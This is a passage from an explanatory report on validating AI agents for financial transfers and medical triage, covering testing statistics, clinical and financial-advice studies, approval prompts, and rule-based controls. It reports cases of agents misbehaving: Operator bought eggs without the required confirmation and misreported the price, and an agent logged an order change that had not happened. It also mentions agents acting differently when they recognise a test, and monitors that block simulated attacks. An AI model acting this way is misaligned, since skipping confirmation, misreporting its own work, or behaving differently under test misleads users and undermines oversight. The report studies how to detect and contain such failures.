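| Confidence before testing that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean tests needed to be 95% confident of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
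| 50% | 32,700 |

A maker that starts with 90% confidence needs little more than a quarter of the 30,000 tests, while one that starts with 50% needs all of them. A safety case's arguments about design and code can provide this starting confidence. But the maker has a motive to exaggerate it, because no instrument can measure an engineer's confidence, and starting at 90% instead of 80% reduces the number of tests needed by 9,000.

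The method helps far more with the block than with the model behind it, because engineers can read the block's code. For Task B, the starting confidence would have to come mostly from earlier tests of similar models. Those tests are weaker evidence, and the maker must not count them twice.

### What the calculation takes for granted

All these figures depend on four assumptions, and an agent can easily break each of them.

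The tests must be a fair sample of real use. Suppose one in 100 users has a plan whose website selects "pay me" by default, the agent always leaves that setting alone, and the tests include no such plan. The agent could then pass a million tests and still fail one user in 100. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the classical definition of reliability doesn't transfer directly to agents, partly because there is no fixed set of demands to sample from. A maker that offers only retirement transfers can come closer to a fair sample by listing its users' plans and testing each in proportion to how many users have it. The agent must also behave the same way in tests as in real use, even when it recognises that it is being tested.

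The tests must be independent. Running 300 transfers 100 times each gives 30,000 runs, but it doesn't show how an agent would handle a 301st kind of website. *One Success Isn't Reliability* accounts for this by treating its 507 tasks as the sample and keeping the 20 runs of each together when it calculates the uncertainty in its scores. Claude Opus 5's average of 66.5% then has a 95% range of roughly 63% to 70%, even after more than 10,000 runs. Agents built on the same model may also share its errors, so their results may not be independent of each other.

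Test results apply only while the system stays the same. Pan and colleagues propose that after any change, including one to the instructions or a tool, the maker retest whatever the change could affect. The websites an agent uses also change. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues altered only the appearance of the screen, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three runs fell from 61% to 56%. Little research examines how long test results stay valid. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers on validating agents and related systems and found only 14 that mainly concerned validity over time.

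The number of tests needed also depends on how well the grader recognises failures. If the grader catches only half of the unwanted payouts, 30,000 tests with no reported failures support a claim that the failure rate is at most one in 5,000, and the maker needs 60,000 to claim one in 10,000. A grader that wrongly reports a failure in one of every 1,000 good transfers would raise about 30 false alarms in a run of 30,000, and somebody would have to check each one.

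In Task A, a grader can look up where the money went and how much the plan withheld. Task B is harder to grade because the right advice depends on what was wrong with the patient. The maker could use old cases in which doctors later made a firm diagnosis, but those patients had all seen a doctor, so the records would include few people who decided their breathlessness could wait.

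## What happens when people follow AI advice on health and money?

An agent whose answers pass every test can still leave its users worse off. In Task B, the question about breathlessness, the user may forget to mention an old heart attack, or may read "see a doctor today" and decide to wait until Monday. Researchers have tested answers much more often than they have tracked what happens to the people who receive them, and they have done both more often for health than for money.

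### ChatGPT's advice on urgency

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's health feature in the week it launched. The team wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood test results. They varied four details in each version: the patient's race, the patient's sex, an obstacle to getting care such as limited insurance, and a comment from a friend or relative about the symptoms. Each detail had two settings, which gave 16 combinations for each of the 60 versions and 960 responses in total.

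Each time it was given a vignette, ChatGPT had to choose one of four levels of urgency: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had already used clinical guidelines to set the right level. For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

ChatGPT advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses to cases where the emergency department was the only correct choice, an under-triage rate of 52%. But those 64 responses came from four vignettes about two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a buildup of acids in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, ChatGPT missed no emergencies. For minor complaints, it advised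 more care than necessary in 83 of 128 responses, but never a visit to the emergency department.

The asthma result is still a bad sign for Task B, because whether breathlessness is an emergency can also depend on how fast the patient is getting worse. ChatGPT's explanations described slightly raised carbon dioxide in the blood as an early warning but then played it down, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

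Comments from friends and relatives had a significant effect only in the borderline vignettes. There, they raised the share of responses that moved to a different level from 3.3% to 13.3%. The raw odds rose about 4.5 times. The published odds ratio of 11.7 makes the increase sound larger because it comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between vignettes. Some comments were falsely reassuring ("My friend said it's nothing serious") and others falsely alarming. Just over half of all the shifts were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 that followed a comment stayed within what the physicians accepted. A user in Task B who adds that a relative blames the heat could therefore change a borderline answer, but probably not a clear one.

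Medical findings had mixed effects, which matters for an agent that reads health records. Adding them raised overall accuracy from 55% to 78% but didn't help with emergencies, where under-triage was 56% with findings and 47% without, a difference that could be due to chance. In one vignette about suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT showed a crisis-line banner in all 16 responses when given only symptoms, but in none after the researchers added normal blood test results, which have no bearing on the danger.

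### The dispute over the answer format

The prompt in that study told ChatGPT to use only the information in the message, ask no clarifying questions and answer with a letter from A to D. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) objected in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that nobody uses a health chatbot this way. They ran the same 60 vignettes through six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, varying the format but not the medical facts. The format made a large difference on the four emergency vignettes.

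| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original format, with a letter | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 21% |

The two language models that graded the free-text answers classified every miss as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The answers were often more careful than that. For ketoacidosis without test results, a typical answer told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, get seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't measure them. A clinician who reviewed a sample of the answers didn't share the original physicians' view that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department.

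The objection makes the 52% figure a less reliable estimate of what happens in ordinary use. It doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested other models and ran only one of the 16 variants of each vignette. On those same variants, ChatGPT Health had missed one of the four emergencies. They also acknowledge that their design can't fully distinguish a change in the advice from a change in how the graders scored it. In an earlier version of their paper, they argued that natural conversation improves the models' performance, but they dropped that claim when the fuller rerun contradicted it.

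Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of the free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had to check or report. A helpline nurse also gives conditional advice, but stays on the line to hear the patient's answer. If the agent in Task B writes "go to the emergency department if you are breathless lying down", its safety depends on whether the user lies down to check, recognises that they are breathless and then goes.

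Later models under-triaged less often in tests, though on different cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* is the closest to Task B because it covers respiratory questions. In 50 high-risk responses per model, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four, Gemini 3.5 Flash eight and Grok 4.1 eleven. Even if the 50 responses were independent, the true rate for a model with four misses could still be as high as about 17%. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, a small British comparison, reports that ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five emergencies to hospital, while the health service's online symptom checker referred one of them to a nurse's call. This is encouraging, but a system that misses 45% of emergencies would still get all five right about one time in 20.

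In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots missed 23 emergencies and stated high confidence every time. They stated high confidence in 96% of all their ratings, so their stated confidence would give a maker almost no help in catching the misses.

### Where the information gets lost

The vignettes in these tests include all the relevant details, but real users have to decide what to mention. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference that makes. They gave 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten invented medical scenarios and asked which health service they needed and which conditions they suspected. Three groups each used a different language model, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

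When the researchers gave models the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 95% of the time on average. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, significantly less often than the control group. The conversation logs show that information was lost in two places.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
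| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

Accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points when users described their symptoms to the model. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

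At least another 34 points were lost between the models' suggestions and the users' answers. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Users listed an average of 1.3 in their answers, of which 39% were right, only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

The gap was much smaller for urgency, the main question in Task B. The models alone chose the right service 56% of the time, and their users at most 44%, about the same as the control group. Part of the problem was the models' own errors. The models date from 2024 and today's are far stronger, so these percentages are out of date. But the gap between a model and its users may remain, because a model with better medical knowledge still can't use a symptom that nobody mentions.

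A maker can't check for this gap cheaply either. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people, and their performance on a scenario was unrelated to people's. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right service either every time or never, while people varied. Scores on medical exam questions were no better at predicting how people would do. A maker that wants 30,000 practice conversations about breathlessness would almost certainly have to simulate the users, and this experiment gives strong reason to doubt the results of such a test.

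Doctors close the first gap by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the final one. An agent with access to the user's records could look up part of that history, such as the old heart attack, but it would still have to ask whether the breathlessness started today or last month.

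### Trials with real patients

In the largest of the trials with real patients, the AI advised clinicians. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without a language model that reviewed their notes and warned of possible mistakes. Clinical officers are practitioners with a three-year diploma who provide much of Kenya's primary care. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and measured treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

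Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher. A large benefit or a large harm is therefore unlikely, but a small benefit remains possible. Notes, diagnoses and treatment plans clearly improved. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, an earlier study from 2025, found the same pattern at the same chain of clinics, where clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The reduction in recorded errors did not lead to a measurable difference in how patients fared two weeks later.

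Trained users also failed to make full use of good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 72%.

Patients have dealt with an AI directly in smaller or less demanding trials. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients chatted with AMIE, a Google system that takes medical histories, before an urgent-care appointment in Boston. A physician watched every conversation live and never had to stop one. In 90% of cases, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in the patient's chart eight weeks later. However, clinic staff had already screened out anyone who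 needed emergency care, so the study couldn't show whether AMIE would miss an emergency. The treating doctors also received AMIE's list before the appointment, which may have influenced the final diagnoses used to grade AMIE.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 2,069 patients in China. Having a chatbot interview patients before they saw a specialist cut the average consultation from 4.4 minutes to 3.1. Patients found it easier to communicate, and doctors valued the chatbot's reports. The trial mainly measured time and experience, and didn't test whether patients' health improved.

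### What happens with money

The consumer organisation Which? asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to invest an annual ISA allowance of £25,000. ISAs are tax-free British savings and investment accounts, and the limit is £20,000. Neither chatbot noticed the deliberate mistake, and a user who followed such advice could pay in more than the rules allow. In Which?'s tests of money questions, Copilot and Google's AI summaries quoted out-of-date capital gains tax rates, and ChatGPT referred a user with a lost pension to a service that no longer exists. Anyone can grade such answers by looking up the rule. Which? checked only a handful, so its tests show that these errors occur but not how often.

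Some answers were wrong only for the person asking. When a question about travel insurance didn't mention the UK, three chatbots gave information that was useless to a British customer, whereas a human adviser would have asked where the customer lived. In Task A, the retirement transfer, the missing facts would include the user's debts, other savings, planned retirement date and reaction to losing money. A recommendation that overlooks any of these can be wrong for the user even if every statement in it is true.

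In a laboratory study, *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) asked 64 participants to play an invented investor based on a short description. An AI adviser first interviewed each participant about the investor's preferences and then discussed several companies' shares. The researchers compared the participants' rankings of the shares with a financial expert's, which were based on how many of the investor's three preferences each share met. The AI often matched human advisers at drawing out preferences, but struggled when those preferences conflicted. When it misunderstood them, its personalised advice had little effect or steered people towards unsuitable shares.

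Participants also couldn't tell good advice from bad. They trusted an adviser told to be extroverted more than a conscientious one, and were more satisfied with it, although its advice was worse. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found a milder form of this problem in health. It randomly assigned adults preparing for a doctor's appointment to a structured AI assistant or a plain chatbot, and analysed the conversations of the 802 who then used their assigned tool for a health question and met the study's criteria. More users of the assistant felt prepared (74% against 57%), and clinicians also rated it higher, but users' and clinicians' ratings of individual conversations weren't significantly correlated. In both fields, a maker can't substitute user satisfaction for expert review.

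The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, tested how well people chose a savings account with help from a page of questions and answers, a chatbot, or both (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025, *Money Talks*). People who had only the chatbot were worse at choosing the right account, even if they used it a lot. In a separate pilot, FCA staff gave over 90% of AI-written definitions of financial terms a score of 4 or 5 out of 5. As with the medical scenarios, good content on its own didn't lead to good decisions. The savings chatbot accepted only preset questions, so an agent that people can talk to freely might do better.

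A simpler tool did better in an earlier FCA trial with nearly 3,500 participants. Bahr reports in *FCA: Debt management a 'promising domain' for robo-advice* that an automated adviser that only helped people repay debts significantly improved their decisions. A maker may not need a general-purpose agent for a single task with a calculable answer.

None of these experiments tested for product bias, a tendency to favour certain providers or funds. Takayanagi and colleagues chose the shares themselves, and the FCA's participants chose from a fixed set of accounts. The agent in Task A could choose from the whole market. A slight preference for one provider would be impossible to detect from any single recommendation, but it could move a great deal of money across millions of users.

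There are more surveys than experiments, but the surveys describe use and attitudes, not outcomes. In the Which? survey, 17% of people said they relied on AI for financial advice. Research for the FCA found that only 40% knew they had no formal route to redress after acting on a general-purpose tool's advice. Among young investors, 86% understood the importance of checking an AI tool's sources, according to FStech's *Young investors trust AI despite gaps in regulatory understanding, warns FCA*. People who know they should check sources don't always do it, so a safety case shouldn't count this awareness as a risk control.

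### When was the advice right?

A doctor can often find the cause of a patient's breathlessness within days. If the agent said the patient could wait and a hospital diagnosed heart failure that night, the agent was wrong. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) made similar checks in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study of AI-assisted care at two Nigerian clinics. On-site physicians examined and treated the same patients, then judged care plans without knowing which ones the AI had influenced. Laboratory tests showed whether patients had certain common illnesses.

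The diagnosis doesn't fully settle whether the advice was right. A user with heart failure who follows advice to wait until Monday and survives was lucky, and the advice was still wrong. Doctors also disagree about how urgent a case is, as they did with the asthma patient. But new facts keep emerging soon after the advice is given, and most of them are direct evidence of whether it was right.

With investments, the later facts are mostly noise. Suppose the agent in Task A picks a fund that will earn 5% a year on average, when a suitable one with the same risk would earn 6%. Over the 15 years until the user turns 65, $180,000 would grow to about $374,000 instead of $431,000, a loss of $57,000. Now suppose the gap between the two funds' returns also varies at random from year to year, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. After *T* years, the average gap has a standard error of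 10/√*T* points. For a true gap of one point to be twice the standard error,

10/√*T* = 0.5, so *T* = 400 years.

Tracking more users doesn't make returns a much better measure of an agent's financial advice. If the agent recommends the same fund to a million people, they all have the same good and bad years. Bad advice can also produce high returns. An agent that puts all of a user's savings into one company's shares has served the user badly, even if the shares double.

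Assessors therefore have to judge investment advice by its *suitability*, meaning whether it fitted the person's goals, finances and ability to bear losses, given what the adviser knew or should have found out at the time. An expert can judge this without waiting for returns. The expert needs to know the user's full circumstances as well as the conversation, because an agent that never asks about credit-card debt can give advice that suits the person described in its notes but not the actual user. The expert scores that Takayanagi and colleagues used covered only three preferences of an invented investor. A real assessment would cover much more, and two advisers might well disagree about it.

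Parts of Task A need no such judgement, because fees, tax rules and contribution limits can be looked up. A maker should grade these parts separately, because an agent can fill in every form correctly and still choose the wrong fund.

### What a safety case could use

A safety case for the fictional agent would need evidence at each step from the user's first message to the user's final action. The existing studies support some of its claims and are defeaters for others.

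| Claim | Most relevant evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises textbook emergencies | No misses in 128 responses (Ramaswamy and colleagues) | Real patients don't describe themselves like textbooks |
| It recognises emergencies that develop gradually | Against: most asthma responses under-triaged | The right answer is disputed, and newer models may do better |
| Users reach the right decision with its help | Against: no better than people without it (Bean and colleagues) | Whether current models ask better questions |
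| AI advice does patients no great harm | Similar treatment failure in both groups (Agweyu and colleagues) | A clinician stood between the AI and the patient |
| Its financial recommendations suit the user | Mixed (Takayanagi and colleagues) | Real investors with complicated finances |
| People choose better financial products with it | Against, for a limited chatbot (Ahmed and colleagues) | Free conversation and real money |

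The Kenyan trial is the strongest study here, but a maker would be tempted to rely on it too much. Its patients had a trained person in the room who could examine them and overrule the tool. Task B has no such person, so the trial supports a claim about a different system.

Task B still lacks a randomised trial in which people with new symptoms use a current agent, connected to their records, and researchers follow what they do next. The comparison group could call a nurse's helpline. Suppose again that one in 100 people who report breathlessness needs emergency care, and that 10% of those people delay dangerously after speaking to a nurse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20% with the agent, the trial would need about 200 emergencies in each group, or 40,000 participants in all. A company with as many health users as OpenAI could find that many quickly. A trial that counted deaths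 would have to be larger still, because deaths are rarer than delays. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients, more than they could recruit.

For Task A, researchers would need to follow people who are moving real retirement savings, some with an agent and some with the provider's usual website and phone line. Advisers who don't know which group each person was in could judge whether each investment was suitable, and researchers could check account records for fees, tax withheld and any money that went to the wrong place. The transfers would take weeks and the tax returns up to about a year, whereas a comparison based on market returns would take 400 years.

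## Do approval prompts and fixed limits contain an agent's errors?

No amount of testing will catch all of an agent's errors, so its maker also needs risk controls that stop an error before it harms the user. The most common is the approval prompt, a request that the user confirm an action before the agent takes it. Safety engineers would rank it low among risk controls.

### The order of preference

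For medical devices, ISO 14971 puts safer design first and warnings last, an order that is common across safety engineering. For a hot pipe near a fuel line, the first choice is to remove the hazard by moving the pipe, followed by insulating it and then putting up a warning sign. Unlike insulation, the sign works only if someone is paying attention.

| Safeguard | Place in the order | In Task A, the retirement transfer | Weakness |
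|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Removes the hazard | The agent can't request a payout | The user has to make the transfer |
| Spending cap | Protection | Limits what one order can lose | A correct transfer is as large as a wrong one |
| Delay before an irreversible step | Protection | Gives the user a day to cancel | Somebody has to look |
| Independent check | Protection | Other software compares the form with the request | It may make the same mistake as the agent |
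| Approval prompt | Between protection and warning | The agent waits for a "yes" | The user may say yes without checking |
| Disclaimer | Warning | Tells the user to check the details | The user may ignore it |

The best safeguard depends on the task. A $100 cap works well for groceries, but in Task A the cap would have to be at least $180,000, which would let the agent send all of the savings to the wrong place. A delay does little harm in Task A because the transfer takes weeks anyway. In Task B, the question about breathlessness, delaying a refill by a day may do no harm, but waiting that long to tell the user to get help could be fatal.

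An approval prompt makes the agent stop and wait for the user. It prevents harm only if the agent asks before acting and the user notices the mistake.

### When the agent doesn't ask

The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025) describes a failure of the first kind. The writer, Geoffrey Fowler, asked Operator, an early computer-use agent from OpenAI, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He logged it in to grocery services that had his credit card on file and walked away from the computer. Operator bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including fees and a tip, without asking him, and then reported the total as $19.68. OpenAI said Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

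Operator's safeguard was largely an instruction to the model. Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* quotes the text, which told the model to ask for final confirmation before purchases and other steps with outside effects. A model can fail to follow an instruction, and apparently nothing outside the model stopped the payment.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that in a test of 607 tasks, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. In an earlier test without safeguards, the model made 13 mistakes in 100 typical tasks. Five were irreversible or possibly severe, including a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. That is close to the 92% confirmation rate, so OpenAI seems to have assumed that users who see a prompt nearly always catch the mistake.

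Besides using approval prompts, OpenAI trained Operator to refuse banking transactions and made it pause on some sensitive sites whenever the user stopped watching. OpenAI also reports that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions such as unauthorised transactions.

### When the user doesn't look

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how often people catch a mistake when an agent asks for approval. The 1,053 participants were paid testers who used Anthropic's programming agent. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

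Anthropic had a stake in these results because it used them to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check called auto mode. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, and someone moving $180,000 would presumably read more carefully. But even in ordinary use, people approved 97% of the agent's individual requests. They rejected 39% of the plans it presented, which suggests they pay more attention to an occasional question about the whole task.

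Psychologists studying cockpit automation call a similar problem complacency. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people handled two simulated flight tasks by hand while automation watched the engine gauges. They caught far fewer of the automation's failures when it had been consistently reliable than when its reliability varied. When watching the gauges was their only task, they did well. A user who approves a transfer while cooking dinner, after the agent has placed 50 correct grocery orders, faces both of the conditions that made people in the experiment miss more failures.

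More prompts can therefore make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) shows this in a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires, though it did not test real people. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

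Fewer, better-timed prompts may work better. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people corrected an agent's mistakes. They finished 13.5% sooner with checks at calculated points during a task than with a single check at the end, and 81% preferred the checks during the task. In Task A, a good time to check would be after the agent has chosen the payment method but before it fills in the rest of the form.

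Makers should be careful about what they infer from a history of approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. An agent that learns to ask less often because the user always says yes could be learning from inattention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to check whether people still notice them. A maker could do this as Anthropic did, by changing only the text of the prompt.

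### What a user could check in Task A

Suppose the agent asks, "Submit the rollover request for $180,000?" The user can check the amount but can't see that the form lists the user as the payee instead of the new account. A more useful prompt would show that the old plan will withhold $36,000 for tax and pay $144,000 into the user's bank account, although the user asked for a direct transfer.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such detail helps. Eighty volunteers each saw one of four kinds of prompt and made 12 decisions. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set.

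| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

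With only 20 people per prompt, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The best prompt still let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests, in a test where unsafe requests were far more common than in real life.

Software that can work out the $36,000 also has enough information to block the request, so asking the user adds little. A prompt is more useful for things only the user knows, such as whether they want cash or have agreed to a particular fund.

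The details in an approval prompt should come from the form itself, because an agent that has mistaken a payout for a rollover will describe it as a rollover. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), an agent logged that it had added three items to a restaurant order, and the participant believed the log, but the order contained only two. In a later test, a clearer display helped people find errors faster but didn't make their final judgements meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

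Even careful users may check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people ran tests and inspected an agent's work, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. The user in Task A could open both websites and see two completed transactions without looking at the line for tax withheld.

A prompt also draws attention to the option the agent has chosen. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked people to supervise Operator on websites with manipulative designs. Supervision helped in 14 of 16 tasks, often because people stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But several participants looked only at the product the agent had selected, and one said they "did not even see other ones". A user who approves one fund in Task A may never see a cheaper one.

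### Rules outside the model

Doshi and colleagues want to reduce this dependence on users. An agent acts by calling *tools*, such as a program that sends an email. Under their proposal, separate software would intercept each call before it runs and apply rules in four tiers. For their calendar agent, the rules include:

- **Block:** Private details must not go into an email to somebody who isn't entitled to them.
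- **Require:** After changing an event, the agent must email each attendee once.
- **Allow:** The first such email to each attendee needs no confirmation that it is necessary.
- **Ask:** The user must decide whether an email may include a private detail.

The rules depend on labels attached to the data. In the example where the agent emails colleagues about the user's medical treatment, the appointment's title would be labeled "private". Anything derived from the title would inherit that label, so the software could block the email by checking the label, without interpreting the text.

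With the rules in place, the mathematical search found no leaks. It also found sequences in which the agent still rescheduled the meeting and told everyone, so the rules didn't block all useful work. But the first result depends on the labels being correct. If the calendar service wrongly labels the appointment "public", the rules will allow the leak.

Hossain and colleagues provide some evidence that similar enforcement can work. They built a monitor that tracks where the contents of each file came from and blocks actions that break the user's restriction. In 120 simulated attacks on an agent using a small model, the monitor cut runs with harmful actions from 52 to 6. The agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks with the monitor, down from 104 without it. When the monitor couldn't see everything the agent had done, it caught only 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps.

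Three rules for Task A might be:

1. **Block:** The agent must not submit a request to the old plan unless the form names the user's own new retirement account as the recipient. A user who wants cash has to request it personally.
2. **Require:** After submitting the request, the agent must check the new account every working day. If any of the money is missing after 14 days, it must tell the user. This leaves at least 46 of the 60 days for putting a mistaken payout right.
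3. **Ask:** Before the agent places an investment order, the user must confirm the fund, the amount and the yearly fee, which software copies from the order form.

Such rules are harder to enforce on a computer-use agent than on the calendar agent. The calendar agent calls a tool named "send_email", while a computer-use agent might call only "click" with a position on the screen. The software enforcing the rules has to read the page to detect that the click will submit a payout. A maker could write code to read each retirement plan's form and block the agent from submitting any form the code doesn't recognise. That is practical for a product that handles transfers from a few hundred known plans, but not for an agent that can visit any website.

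### Layers that fail together

People often call controls like these "guardrails". The University of York's white paper *AI Guardrails* (2024) questions whether this idea is too simple and looks to safety engineering for more specific ways to control the risks of general-purpose AI. One such approach, common in the chemical industry, is *layers of protection* analysis. Engineers list the barriers between each hazard and the harm it could cause, estimate how often each barrier fails when needed, and check whether the barriers fail independently.

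Suppose two pieces of software check every transfer form in Task A, and each misses one in 100 wrong payouts. If their misses are independent, both miss only one in 10,000. But both might read the same misleading label on a website that calls a payout a "rollover distribution". If each check misses a share *p* of wrong payouts, and a fraction *c* of those misses have a shared cause, the share that gets past both is approximately

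*cp* + [(1 − *c*)*p*]².

| Misses with a shared cause | Wrong payouts that pass both checks |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 925 |
| 50% | About 1 in 199 |

If half of the misses have a shared cause, the two checks together let through about 50 times as many wrong payouts as we would estimate by multiplying their miss rates. Making either check more accurate on other websites would hardly help.

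Anthropic's experiment shows the same effect on a small scale. Auto mode blocked 937 dangerous commands (89%) and allowed 116. The testers caught six of those 116, so adding their judgement to auto mode would have raised the number blocked only to 943. They would have caught about 16 if their judgement had been unrelated to the software's. The commands that got past the software were probably harder for people to recognise as dangerous too.

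Layers are more likely to fail independently if they use different information. Fowler learned about the eggs from his credit-card app, which reported the payment independently of Operator. The second rule for Task A works similarly, because the new provider's records show whether the money arrived even if the agent misread the old plan's form. The agent still has to read those records correctly, so an alert sent directly from the provider to the user would be better.

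### Advice that breaks no rule

A rule can stop a payment to the wrong account, but it can't determine whether an investment is wise. Software could restrict the agent in Task A to a list of low-cost funds and still let it put all the money into shares when the user will need half of it next year. Preventing that with a rule would require information about the user's plans, and somebody would have to decide in advance what suits each kind of user.

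In Task B, rules can hold the refill and make the agent ask about the user's medical history, as the hazard analysis required. But the agent still has to judge how urgent the case is, and "see a doctor next week" may be right for one person and fatal for another. An approval prompt helps little because the user can't judge how urgent it is either.

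## How could an agent be released in stages and kept safe through updates?

The maker can learn some things about an agent only when real people use it, such as how often it attempts a wrong payout in the retirement transfer (Task A) or what users do with its advice about breathlessness (Task B). *Staged validation* limits the harm done in the meantime by releasing the agent in steps, each with more exposure or autonomy, and requiring the maker to produce evidence before taking the next step.

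### Trials of drugs and clinical AI

Drug developers have worked in stages for decades. The phase sizes below are typical, and each phase lets developers answer a question they could not answer in the previous one.

| Phase | People | What it can newly reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Whether humans tolerate the drug, which animal tests can't settle |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Whether it seems to work against the disease, and at what dose |
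| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Whether it beats a placebo or the existing treatment |
| 4, after approval | Thousands or more | Rare harms, and effects on people the trials left out |

Phase 4 drug studies exist because earlier trials can miss rare side effects. By the rule of three, a side effect seen in none of 3,000 patients could still affect one patient in 1,000.

Developers of clinical AI start by testing a system on stored cases. They then often use *shadow mode*, running it on real cases while its output affects nobody. Shadow mode can show that live data are worse than stored data, for instance because a blood test result arrives hours after the decision it was meant to inform. It can't show what clinicians would do with the output, so researchers also need a small, closely supervised live study. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline by an international group of experts, lists what such a study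 should report, including errors, how often users agreed with the system, how their use of it changed with practice, and any changes to the system during the study. Only a larger comparative trial, like the Kenyan one, can show whether patients do better.

### How twin-engine aircraft earned longer routes

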